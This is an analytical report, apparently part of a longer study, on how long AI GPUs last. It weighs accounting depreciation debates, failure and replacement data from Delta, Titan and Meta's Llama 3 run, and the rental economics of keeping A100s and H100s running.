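| 4 | $6,667 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 5 | $6,667 | $0 | $2,400 |
| 6 | $6,667 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Total for years 1 to 3 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |

An owner who matched the expense to the benefit would charge $32,000 in the first three years, which is $12,000 more than under the six-year schedule and $8,000 less than under the three-year schedule. In the first year alone, even the three-year schedule gives too small a charge. So Burry could be right that companies overstate their current profits even if all their chips run for the full six years.

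### The argument in late 2026

A year after Burry's post, the rental market for older GPUs had strengthened. In November 2025 the Bloomberg columnist pointed to slumping rents, but by November 2026 the founder of Silicon Data, which publishes daily rental benchmarks, said rents for some older chips had risen. Duprey links this to a shortage. Kress had said in August that Nvidia's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve" and that supply would stay tight at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year.

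That counts against the prediction that old chips would quickly become worthless, but a shortage raises the price of nearly any working chip. Duprey notes that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. He also observes that Burry's thesis is about accounting, and that old GPUs could keep some commercial value even if it is right.

Usvyatsky expected companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon and shorten them for GPUs, and theCUBE Research expected the industry to settle on five years. The largest companies have not done so yet. Amazon and Meta made their last changes at the start of a calendar year, so the next obvious time for a change is January 2027.

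Cooper, writing in September 2026, was not persuaded that the hyperscalers' estimates are unreasonable. He argued in part that managers who choose too long a life must later either raise depreciation or record a loss when they retire equipment early, and must explain either one to investors. This gives managers a real incentive not to overstate the life, though a weak one if they expect to have left by then.

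Cooper instead blames the accounting rules, first because they let companies pool parts that wear out at different speeds. Suppose a server contains $240,000 of GPUs that will last four years and $60,000 of other equipment that will last eight. Depreciated separately, they cost $67,500 a year for the first four years. If the owner uses a single six-year life for the whole server, the charge is $50,000 a year. The owner may have picked six years in good faith as a rough average, but an outsider who takes it for the life of the GPUs will overestimate that life by two years.

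His other complaint is that companies correct their estimates only going forward, so any profits they have already overstated stay as reported.

### Three years of what?

In November 2026, Rajgopal argued that people were mixing up three questions: whether companies depreciate their chips too slowly, as Burry alleged; whether a company is spending enough just to keep up with its competitors; and whether the investment earns more than it costs to finance. He thinks each question needs its own evidence, and that the fact that a chip still works after many years proves neither that the accounting is right nor that the purchase was a good one.

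Whether a chip's accounting life is overstated depends on whether the test is how long the chip runs, how soon its owner must buy newer ones, or how much it earns. If a chip is still running overnight batch jobs in its sixth year, a six-year accounting life looks about right. But the owner may have had to buy newer chips in the third year to keep customers, much sooner than the depreciation schedule implied. And if the old chip's rents were disappointing, the owner might have done better buying government bonds.

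Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from people quoting the following periods as if they were competing estimates of how long a chip lasts.

| Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Time between new generations of Nvidia chips | Nvidia's release schedule |
| 1 to 2 years | Time for which a chip is good enough to train leading models | SiliconANGLE |
| 2.5 years | Time over which owners should charge the cost, according to Burry | IBTimes UK |
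| 4 years | Average length of a customer's first contract at CoreWeave | Advisor Perspectives |
| 5 to 6 years | Accounting life at the hyperscalers | Company filings |
| 7 to 9 years | Time from a model's launch until large clouds stopped renting it out | Zeoli |

All of these can be true at once, except that Burry's figure conflicts with the hyperscalers' accounting lives. Even companies whose main business is renting out GPUs disagree about how long the accounting life should be. CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years, Lambda over five and Nebius over four, while Scaleway, a French competitor, considers three realistic.

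When a chip retires depends on what its owner does with it after it has lost most of its value. Rajgopal distinguishes what a chip cost from what the same computing power would cost today. If $10,000 now buys as much computing power as a chip that cost $40,000 three years ago, the old chip has lost three-quarters of its value by the second measure. But its owner has already paid for it, and replacing it would cost another $10,000. Switching it off would add to the owner's loss as long as it earns more than it costs to run and its slot isn't needed for a better chip.

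Burry's old airliners fit this description, since they are worth little but still fly. If the hyperscalers moved to a three-year depreciation schedule, they would report lower profits and keep running the same chips. Burry could therefore be right about a three-year accounting life while S(3), the share of a cohort still in service after three years, remained close to 100%.

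## How often do AI chips fail for good?

Recent AI chips seem to break rarely, at least in their first few years. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, engineers replaced fewer than 1% of the Nvidia GPUs a year. More pessimistic claims also circulate, but they are poorly supported. A figure of 9% a year counts interruptions rather than permanent failures, and a figure of 30% a year conflicts with the records it is based on. Critics of AI spending often cite an unnamed Google engineer who gave GPUs three years at most, but that remark has no data behind it. If any of these claims were right, breakage alone would remove a large part of every cohort within six years.

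### Meta's 419 interruptions

The 9% figure is based on details Meta published in 2024 about training Llama 3 405B, a large language model. Shilov reports in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that Meta used 16,384 H100s and that the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs, including the NVLink connections between them, caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72.

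Together that makes 220 interruptions. Dividing by the number of GPUs and scaling up from 54 days to a year gives

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09, or 9% a year.

Shilov treats this as the rate at which the processors fail, and multiplies it by three to get 27% over three years. (At a constant rate it would be 24%, because a dead chip can't die again.)

However, not all of these 220 interruptions were permanent chip failures. A training run of this kind divides its work among all the GPUs, so a fault in one stops the rest, and engineers then restart the job from its last saved state. The faulty GPU may need only a reset, and it may fail again a week later and be counted twice. Some NVLink faults come from a bad connector, which engineers can fix without scrapping a chip.

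The 9% is more useful as a rough upper limit. A GPU that failed permanently during the run would nearly always have stopped the job, so the number of permanent failures was probably not much higher than 220 and may have been far lower.

### What happens after a fault

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how A100s and H100s handle faults. Most faults never get past the early steps of this process.

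1. The memory stores extra check bits, known as an error-correcting code. If one bit flips, the GPU corrects it and carries on.
2. If two bits flip together, or single-bit errors recur in the same place, the GPU can detect the error but can't correct it. It stops the program that was using the bad address and takes that page of memory out of use, while other programs keep running.
3. At the next reset, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one. This is called row remapping, and an A100 or H100 can do it up to 512 times. Earlier generations had no spare rows and could only retire up to 64 pages.
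4. For many faults outside the memory, such as a GPU that stops responding to its server, engineers reset the GPU or reboot the server.
5. If the GPU has no spare rows left, keeps producing errors or won't start, engineers replace it.

Recovering from a temporary fault can take many hours. After one memory error on an H100, the server was unavailable for 19 hours while engineers cleared it of jobs and reset it. Recovery from a different kind of fault on an A100 took 23 hours, while another H100 was back in two minutes. All three incidents interrupted work, but none of the chips failed permanently.

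Delta's 448 A100s logged 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, which is more than 13 per GPU per year. Most of these errors came from the unit that manages memory addresses. A bug in a user's program can trigger that kind of error, so an error does not necessarily mean that the chip has failed for good.

Nvidia has since added another repair step for some GPUs of the H100's Hopper generation. Before the owner returns a GPU, diagnostic software can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses on the chip, according to an Nvidia advisory to customers. The GPU then continues to operate normally. The repair is meant to avoid unnecessary returns, so it lowers the replacement rate by keeping repairable chips in service.

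The repair also caused working, untampered GPUs to fail attestation under several older versions of Nvidia's driver. It changes the hardware configuration that the chip measures and reports, and those versions did not recognize the new values as legitimate, so the checks failed with errors about mismatched measurements. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability and tells customers to install a newer driver. Since a driver update solves the problem, a repaired chip evidently still identifies itself with its original device key.

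Anyone who uses attestation to track chips should expect more cases like this. An inspector who assumed that a failed check meant tampering would have falsely accused owners of repaired GPUs, and one who assumed it meant the chip had left service would have undercounted the chips still in use.

### Replacements on Delta

The Delta data include a count of the GPUs that engineers removed, which the Llama 3 figures lack. The A100 records run from October 2022 to March 2025. The H100 records cover only the last 146 days of that period, and these H100s are a version that Nvidia packages with its own processor.

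| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| GPU-years | 1,099 | 243 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacement rate per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.1% to 0.9% | 0.1% to 3.0% |
| Average utilization | 51% | 41% |

A GPU-year is one GPU in service for one year, so 448 GPUs observed for 895 days make 448 × 895 / 365 = 1,099 GPU-years. Dividing the four replacements by that number gives the rate.

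The counts come from Cui and colleagues, but we calculated the rates and intervals. For the intervals, we assumed that replacements happen independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. For the A100s, a true average of 1.09 replacements over the whole period would give a 2.5% chance of seeing four or more, and a true average of 10.24 would give a 2.5% chance of seeing four or fewer. Dividing both averages by 1,099 GPU-years gives an interval of 0.1% to 0.9% a year.

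Six replacements are too few to show that H100s break more often than A100s. If both models had the same replacement rate, at least two of the six would still involve H100s about 30% of the time. The H100s were also new, and electronics tend to fail more in their first months.

The causes of the replacements do suggest a difference, however. The four A100s would not start up, while the two H100s had uncorrectable memory errors and had failed to remap the faulty rows. Such errors occurred about once every 32 years per A100 and once every 10 years per H100. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, 96 gigabytes against 40. The H100 also had somewhat more errors per gigabyte, yet Nvidia kept the number of spare rows at 512. The H100s had far fewer errors than the A100s in other components. If later chips add more memory without adding spare rows, memory may cause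 a growing share of replacements.

Records from other machines also suggest that memory faults rarely disable a GPU permanently. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, examined 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation in Delta and two larger American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. Their logs cover 259 to 388 days, depending on the machine. On each machine, fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs had a double-bit error, which the memory can detect but not correct. Even if the operators had replaced every one of those GPUs, they would have lost less than 0.8% of their GPUs a year to memory faults.

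The number of double-bit errors, by contrast, was more than 2,500 times as high on Polaris as on Delta, relative to each machine's size, because a faulty GPU can produce errors in bursts. Polaris recorded 39,144 on one day in October 2023. Error counts can therefore make one machine look thousands of times less reliable than another even when only a few GPUs on either are faulty.

A bigger worry is that Delta may not resemble a commercial AI data center. It serves university researchers across the United States, about 74% of its jobs use a single GPU, and its chips are busy only about half the time. Delta's engineers noticed that one common type of A100 fault tended to occur during heavy machine-learning benchmarks. A reset or reboot usually cleared the fault, but its timing suggests that AI work is harder on the hardware than Delta's average job. However, Zhu and colleagues found no strong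 correlation between memory errors and temperature, power or utilization.

If chips in commercial data centers broke ten times as often as Delta's, about 4% of A100s and 8% of H100s would be replaced each year. Even then, 80% of the A100s and 61% of the H100s would last six years.

### Titan's GPUs and the 30% rate

Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer whose GPUs suffered from corroding resistors, had a much worse record than Delta. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), which covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, reports that the laboratory had to rework the GPUs three times, twice on their mechanical assembly and once on their circuit boards.

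*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects from the research group Epoch AI, uses that study to set its depreciation rate for computing hardware. It states that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. If chips fail at a constant rate, that rate is 1 divided by the average time to failure, which here is 1/2.8, or about 0.36 a year. *GATE* rounds this down to 0.3, or 30% a year.

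The failure counts don't support the 30% annual rate in *GATE*. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-years would produce 30,000 failures. Min and colleagues count 4,220 failures in the batch installed before 2016, of which 1,127 were GPUs that lost contact with their server and 3,093 were GPUs with double-bit memory errors. Only a few of the newer GPUs failed. In 100,000 GPU-years, 4,220 failures is about 4% a year, roughly a seventh of the rate in *GATE*.

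That average combines the defective older batch with the better replacements. The older batch certainly failed more often, but it can't have failed often enough to support the 30% figure. By the end of 2015, Titan's 18,688 GPUs had been running for about three years, or 56,000 GPU-years in total. Even if the older batch had stopped running then, 4,220 failures would be only 7.5% a year.

These figures are approximate because they count only the two main types of failure, and some GPUs with double-bit errors were salvageable. A broader measure is the number of GPUs removed from the machine. More than 30,000 GPUs served in Titan's 18,688 positions, so Oak Ridge must have removed more than 11,000 before the final shutdown, or about 11% a year. Most of these had no recorded failure, and Oak Ridge presumably removed many because it expected them to fail. Even this count is only about a third of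 what a failure rate of 30% a year would require.

*GATE* does not show the calculation behind its figure of 2.8 years. It may be the average age of the GPUs that failed, which leaves out the GPUs that didn't. Suppose that ten out of 100 new chips fail over three years, at an average age of 1.5 years. That average seems to imply a failure rate of 67% a year. But the chips have run for 90 × 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 285 GPU-years, so the actual rate is 10/285, or 3.5% a year.

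Alternatively, 2.8 years may be the average time a GPU spent in Titan, whether or not it failed. Dividing 100,000 GPU-years by 30,000 GPUs gives a little over three years, which is close. That average would include GPUs that were still working when the laboratory switched the machine off.

*GATE* also says that the GPUs installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years, but Titan shut down in August 2019, so none of them could have run there that long. A 30% rate might still be reasonable for an economic model if it represents chips losing value as better ones appear, but it would need a different justification.

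Titan's GPUs also show that cooling can affect how often chips fail. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, with cold air coming from below. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that GPUs in the top cage were the most likely to fail and those in the bottom cage the least likely.

Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, estimates how long a properly cooled GPU lasts from the published survival curves for Titan, using the bottom cage, which was the best-cooled third of the machine. He finds that more than 95% of these GPUs survived for three years. After six years, the survival rate was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst. These figures are better than Titan's average, but they show that GPUs of that era could run for six years in good conditions.

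Summit, which replaced Titan at Oak Ridge, provides weaker evidence. It ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had bought another 27,000 to keep it going. If 30% of the chips had failed each year, Summit would have needed about 8,000 replacements a year, which would probably have been reported. A failure rate of 1% or 2% would have meant a few hundred replacements a year, which could easily have gone unreported.

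### Where "one to three years" comes from

A person described as a principal architect for generative AI at Google's parent company, Alphabet, said of GPUs under constant heavy use for a year or two, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most." An anonymous technology investor who posts as Tech Fund shared the quotation in October 2024. Shilov reported it in Tom's Hardware, which could not verify the person's identity.

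The claim was a guess by one architect, who introduced it with "I think", but later writers stated it more firmly. Shilov's article gave a typical life of one to two years, and three at most, for GPUs at 60% to 70% utilization. Kshirsagar then cited the claim as one of the technical analyses that had "converged" on one to three years.

Goedecke traced the quotation further back, probably to an interview for Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Other Tech Fund posts from that month have the same format, and some credit Tegus. He thinks the architect was probably real, but that people in these interviews have a reason to sound sure of themselves. He also wonders why someone who knew how often Google's GPUs failed would not have given the number.

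GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* reports that Google denied the claim and called the unnamed source's comments inaccurate. Google has an interest in denying it, since it rents out GPUs and spreads their cost over six years. The article also quotes Jon Peddie, a graphics-industry analyst, who says that switching a chip on and off is what damages it, because the temperature changes strain its connections. If he is right, a GPU that runs steadily around the clock may wear out more slowly than one that keeps starting and stopping.

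Delta's A100s allow a rough test of the claim. Engineers replaced 4 of the 448 GPUs over 895 days at 51% utilization. If wear depends on hours of use, those 895 days equal about 700 days at 65% utilization, the middle of the range in Shilov's article. If the claim were right, most of the GPUs would have failed or been failing by that point, just short of two years.

The test is imperfect because "utilization" can mean different things. Delta's figure comes from Nvidia's monitoring software, and nobody knows which measure the architect had in mind. The 38% utilization that Shilov gives for the Llama 3 run compares the calculations the GPUs performed with their theoretical maximum, so a GPU can be busy all day and still score 38%. But no plausible adjustment for these differences could raise the loss from less than 1% of the chips to most of them.

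Other evidence for a longer life is mostly anecdotal. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. This is stronger evidence about Amazon's servers than about its GPUs, because technicians may have replaced GPUs inside them. He also found an anonymous online comment about a university cluster that had run for six years with fewer than 20% of its GPUs failing, which is less than 4% a year.

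Some people who think AI hardware has a short economic life agree that it doesn't break quickly. A Fortune article (2026) puts that life at about three years, but attributes this to falling profits and says the equipment does not wear out.

### What the rates imply after six years

The table shows what share of a cohort would survive at various constant rates if chips left service only by breaking.

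| Rate per year | Where it comes from | Left after 6 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A100 replacements on Delta | 98% | 96% |
| 0.8% | H100 replacements on Delta | 95% | 92% |
| 3% | Top of the interval for Delta's H100s | 84% | 74% |
| 4% | Failures on Titan | 79% | 67% |
| 9% | Interruptions of the Llama 3 run | 58% | 41% |
| 30% | *GATE* | 17% | 5% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows matters a lot for the attrition hypothesis. Out of ten million vulnerable chips, about 9.5 million would still work after six years at a failure rate of 0.8% a year, but only about 1.7 million would at 30%. If the Delta rates are close to typical, very few chips break in the first six years, and nearly all of the attrition has to come from owners retiring chips that still work.

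The ten-year column is much less certain than the six-year one. At a constant 0.4% a year, half of a cohort would still be working after 173 years, which is implausible. The rate must rise as parts wear out, but Delta's records are too short to show at what age, and even the oldest A100s are only about six years old.

Titan shows that a short study can miss a hidden defect. A study of its first 895 days, as long as Cui and colleagues watched Delta's A100s, would have ended in the spring of 2015, months before the wave of resistor failures began. A similar defect in a recent chip could affect millions of units, because one company now supplies so much of the market. The failure rates for A100s and H100s may also not apply to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs or Chinese accelerators, which differ in memory, power use and packaging.

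Breakage also supports the attrition hypothesis less than the survival figures imply, because owners usually replace a dead chip. If the replacement is the same model, its key is just as vulnerable, so the number of vulnerable chips in service stays the same. The formula for V(T) accounts for this if N(c) includes the spares and warranty replacements that manufacturers ship. Otherwise, it counts the chips that died but not their replacements. A failed chip may also return to service if its manufacturer repairs it and sends it to another customer.

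### The records that would settle it

Operators can release detailed failure data, as Oak Ridge has done. Ostrouchov and colleagues published a record for each GPU that includes its serial number, position, batch, time in service, and whether and how it failed. Other researchers have used these records to draw survival curves and test their own models.

The hyperscalers presumably keep similar records for much larger fleets, since they need them to order spares and make warranty claims. Meta must also know how many of the GPUs behind those 220 interruptions went back to work, which would be enough to show how far the 9% figure is from a true failure rate. Nvidia can count the GPUs that customers return, but its advisory on memory repair doesn't give the number of chips that have needed a repair.

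The most useful data an operator could release would be a table for each chip model showing how many units it installed each year, how many it removed at each age and why. The table would also need to show how many of the removed chips the operator scrapped, sold or sent for repair. The operator could publish all of this without identifying its customers or their work.

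## When does an old chip stop being worth running?

Because few AI chips break in their first six years, most will leave service when their owners decide to switch them off. An owner with spare power should keep a chip running as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. In late 2026, even the A100, launched in 2020, easily did so. An owner without spare power must also consider what a newer chip could earn using the same power. At late-2026 prices, this comparison favored replacing A100s but was inconclusive for H100s.

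### Owners with spare power

With power and space to spare, it makes sense to keep a chip running while

u × p > c,

where p is the hourly rent, u is the share of hours in which a customer rents the chip, and c is the hourly cost of electricity, hosting and upkeep. The purchase price does not appear, because switching the chip off won't bring that money back. A company that uses its own chips can apply the same rule, taking p as the price of renting the same computing power elsewhere.

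In September 2026, Zeoli put A100 rents at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cash cost of running one at about $0.40. Colocation (space, cooling and a power connection in someone else's data center) accounts for $0.36 of that, and electricity for $0.05. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills 2026), a post by the rental company Massed Compute, lists A100s at similar rents of $1.35 and $1.38 an hour on October 8, depending on the version. These are asking prices, so some customers may pay less.

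The table applies the rule to Zeoli's range and the lower Massed Compute price, using a cost of $0.40 for every hour of the year.

| Hourly rent | Share of hours needed to break even | Yearly cash if customers rent it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1.02 | 39% | $2,800 |
| $1.35 | 30% | $4,800 |
| $1.58 | 25% | $6,200 |

Zeoli's $0.40 an hour covers only power and colocation, not technicians, spare parts or customer support. If those doubled the total to $0.80, an A100 rented out 70% of the time would lose money at $1.02 an hour but still make about $1,300 a year at $1.35.

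Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli calculates that the rent has fallen by 18% a year since. If the rent kept falling at that rate from $1.35 an hour, and costs stayed at $0.40, a chip rented 70% of the time would stop covering its costs in early 2031. A chip rented all the time would cover its costs until late 2032, when the oldest A100s will be 12. The real decline may be slower, because Zeoli compares a hyperscaler's launch price with a 2026 market range that includes cheaper sellers. At least one customer expects to want A100s until 2029, under a contract CoreWeave signed in August 2026.

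### Owners short of power

When power is scarce, whether an old chip is worth running also depends on how it compares with its possible replacement. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) frames this comparison in terms of revenue per kilowatt.

Suppose that one new chip uses as much power as n old ones. Power and hosting cost the same either way, so for each rented hour the swap adds

p(new) − n × p(old)

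to the owner's income. The owner should retire the old chips if this extra income, over the new chip's useful years, repays the new chip's price with a reasonable return.

According to Goedecke's rough figures, the B100, an early Blackwell chip, supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. If customers pay the same price per unit of work, a B100 would rent for 5 × $1.35 = $6.75 an hour. The two A100s it displaces rent for a total of $2.70 an hour, so the swap adds $4.05 an hour in revenue, or about $24,800 a year at 70% use.

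The new chip's cost is less certain. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's newsletter, puts the price of a B200, the main Blackwell model, at $40,000. A share of the server and network might add $20,000, though that figure is an assumption. At $60,000 in total, replacing the A100s pays for itself in 2.4 years if rents hold steady, or 2.9 years if they fall by 18% a year.

Whether an H100 is still worth running depends on which rental prices its owner believes. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, so one B200 displaces about 1.4 H100s in the same power budget. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour and the B200 at $9.52 on November 28. A week later, Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gave B200 prices of $8.92 from the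 data company Ornn and $6.62 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table uses the highest and lowest of these B200 prices.

| Chips replaced | Rent of the new chip | Extra income in the first year | Years to repay $60,000, rents steady | Years to repay, rents falling 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A100s | $6.75 | $24,800 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1.4 H100s | $6.62 | $14,800 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| 1.4 H100s | $9.52 | $32,500 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

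Swapping in a B200 is a bargain at $9.52, but at $6.62, with rents falling, the B200 would take longer than its six-year accounting life to pay for itself.

Published speeds suggest a stronger case for replacing old chips than rental prices do. According to Temple 8, a B200 produces about 12,305 tokens (short pieces of text, the unit in which AI companies usually sell their models' output) a second and an H100 produces 3,000. The B200 therefore produces four times as many per chip and nearly three times as many per watt. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, puts the gain from Hopper to Blackwell at about 30 times in the best deployments, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. Yet customers pay only two to three times as much to rent a B200 as an H100, presumably because few workloads get the full benefit.

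### Why power-limited owners still keep A100s

By this arithmetic, owners short of power should already be scrapping their A100s. CoreWeave appears to be short of power, but it has committed some of its A100s until 2029. Sean (2026) reports in *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* that only about 1.7 of the 4.6 gigawatts the company has contracted for are live. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so the missing 2.9 gigawatts could power about 1.4 million.

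Old chips can remain worth running partly because the buildings that house them may not be able to support new ones. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes these GPUs' continued profitability to both power constraints and older facilities. A hall designed for A100s may have enough total power for Blackwell chips, but too little power or cooling in each rack.

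The power shortage also keeps old chips profitable. Chips waiting for a grid connection can't compete for customers, which raises the rent on every chip already running. An owner who buys new chips will install them in a finished, empty hall before replacing old chips that still work. If new chips are also scarce, the owner may not be able to buy enough to do both.

Loan terms can discourage a swap too. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two competitors, IREN and Nscale, do not let them sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, so they can't easily recover part of the cost of a new chip by selling the old one. It also says that owners rarely move or dismantle a rack once they have installed it, so when a contract ends, they decide the lowest rent they will accept by comparing it with leaving the rack switched off.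 Owners with spare power make the same comparison.

Old GPUs may not last as long as ordinary servers did. Owners kept earning money from aging servers by moving them to less demanding work. theCUBE Research leaves open whether the same will happen with AI fleets, which are more expensive, more constrained by power and changing faster.

### How H100 rents fell and recovered

The H100's price history shows how quickly the inputs to both rules can change. The first six prices below come from Zeoli. The October 2026 figure comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the last from the EconoTimes report on B200 prices.

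| Date | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot index |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Spot index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transaction index |
| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | Implied price |

These are different kinds of price, so the changes between them are approximate. Spot prices are for short rentals, and customers who commit for a year normally pay less per hour. Part of the apparent drop from $3.60 to $1.70 therefore comes from comparing two kinds of price. Advertised prices are higher still, with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates in the October week when the transaction index was $2.74.

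Rents fell through 2024 and most of 2025 as supply caught up with demand. SemiAnalysis describes rental companies cutting prices to rent out their many idle GPUs before newer models arrived. Most observers expected the Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down further.

Instead, demand rose faster than supply. SemiAnalysis attributes this to AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models may matter most for old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, and argues that demand for open-weight models extends the useful life of older GPUs.

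New supply also came more slowly than planned. In early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new deployments. AI developers also renewed their contracts for H100s, so those chips did not return to the market. SemiAnalysis found that some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s to rent, half the providers it asked had none left.

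For owners with spare power, even the lowest H100 rent was well above the running cost. A customer on a one-year contract pays for every hour, so the owner received the full $1.70, about four times Zeoli's $0.40 running cost. Zeoli uses the same cost for the A100 and the H100, but the H100 draws more power. If its cost were proportionally higher, at $0.70, the rent would still have been more than twice that.

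For owners short of power, whether to keep an old chip depends on the gap between its rent and a new chip's, even when the old chip's rent is rising. The investor Tunguz tracks the gap between the B200 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 and had widened to $1.80 by the second quarter of 2026. On the EconoTimes figures, it was $2.64 on November 28. Tunguz reads the widening gap as a sign that older chips are losing value, but the gap can also widen while their rents are rising. In the week to November 28, the H100's rent rose by about $0.06 an hour and the B200's by $0.43. This gave owners with plenty of power more reason to keep their H100s, but gave owners short of power more reason to replace them. The H200's rent rose by $0.88, so its gap with the B200 narrowed. By then, 1.4 H200s earned slightly more than one B200 while using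 about as much power, so even owners short of power had no reason to swap them.

### The case for three years

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. According to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), he considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the capital tied up in it. By that test, an H100 earns a $36,000 profit in its second year, a 137% return. In its fourth year it loses more than $4,400, and the results get worse quickly after that.

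His other argument is that the hyperscalers can't get electricity fast enough, and each year's chips do far more computing per watt. He concludes that they must replace a huge part of their equipment every year just to maintain the same capacity. He estimates that only about a third of their spending pays for growth.

Zeoli's figures for the same chip differ widely. He assumes that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 works 6,132 hours a year. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and about $12,000 in each of the fourth, fifth and sixth. About half of the six-year total of roughly $101,000 comes in the first two years, so both men expect most of the money to come early.

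Zeoli and Brightman disagree about whether the purchase price still counts. To compare their views, we can subtract the charges Brightman would include from Zeoli's figure for the fourth year, using a six-year schedule and a 10% cost of capital.

| Fourth year of an H100 | Rent of $2.35 an hour | Rent of $1.10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cash after running costs | $12,000 | $4,300 |
| Depreciation | −$6,700 | −$6,700 |
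| Cost of capital on the remaining $20,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Profit or loss | $3,300 | −$4,400 |

On these assumptions, Brightman's loss corresponds to a rent of about $1.10, well below the market price in late 2026. He may instead have assumed higher running costs or faster depreciation. Either way, the chip in the right-hand column loses $4,400 by his test but brings in $4,300 in cash, so its owner would be worse off without it.

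Brightman's test suits an investor deciding whether to buy more chips. If an H100 can't earn back its price and a fair return, buying it was a mistake, even if it runs for another decade. But the owner of a chip already in the rack can save only its running costs by switching it off. The three-year figure is therefore too short to use for the attrition hypothesis wherever power is available.

Brightman's power argument does not depend on the purchase price, and the table of replacement costs supports it for A100s. But it implies large-scale removals, and there is little sign of them so far. Amazon's early retirements were small, and Amazon says they included no A100 servers. Much of what Brightman calls maintenance spending may be spending to keep up with competitors, with companies adding new chips alongside the old ones.

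### What could retire many chips at once

All A100s earn similar rents and cost similar amounts to run, so they could become unprofitable at about the same time. If the chips are always rented out, an A100's rent would have to fall 70%, from $1.35 an hour to $0.40, to equal its running cost. An H100's rent of $2.95 an hour would have to fall 76% if the chip costs $0.70 an hour to run, or 86% if it costs $0.40.

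Prices have fallen that much before. The H100's price dropped by about 79% from the summer of 2023 to October 2025, although part of that drop reflects differences in contract type. A second drop of 79% would leave the H100 at about $0.63 and the A100 at $0.29.

An old chip could stop being worth running if the companies that rent chips come under financial pressure. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that AI companies paid more to rent each GPU in 2026 while the price of the tokens they sold plunged, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers. Usage kept growing, but customers' spending slowed sharply, especially among the companies that use AI the most. More efficient models can make up the difference for a while, but if they stop doing so, AI companies will have to rent fewer chips or pay less for them.

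By early December there were some signs of a glut. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. Parekh expected US curbs on Chinese customers to free up more chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and brokers told the publication that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they no longer needed.

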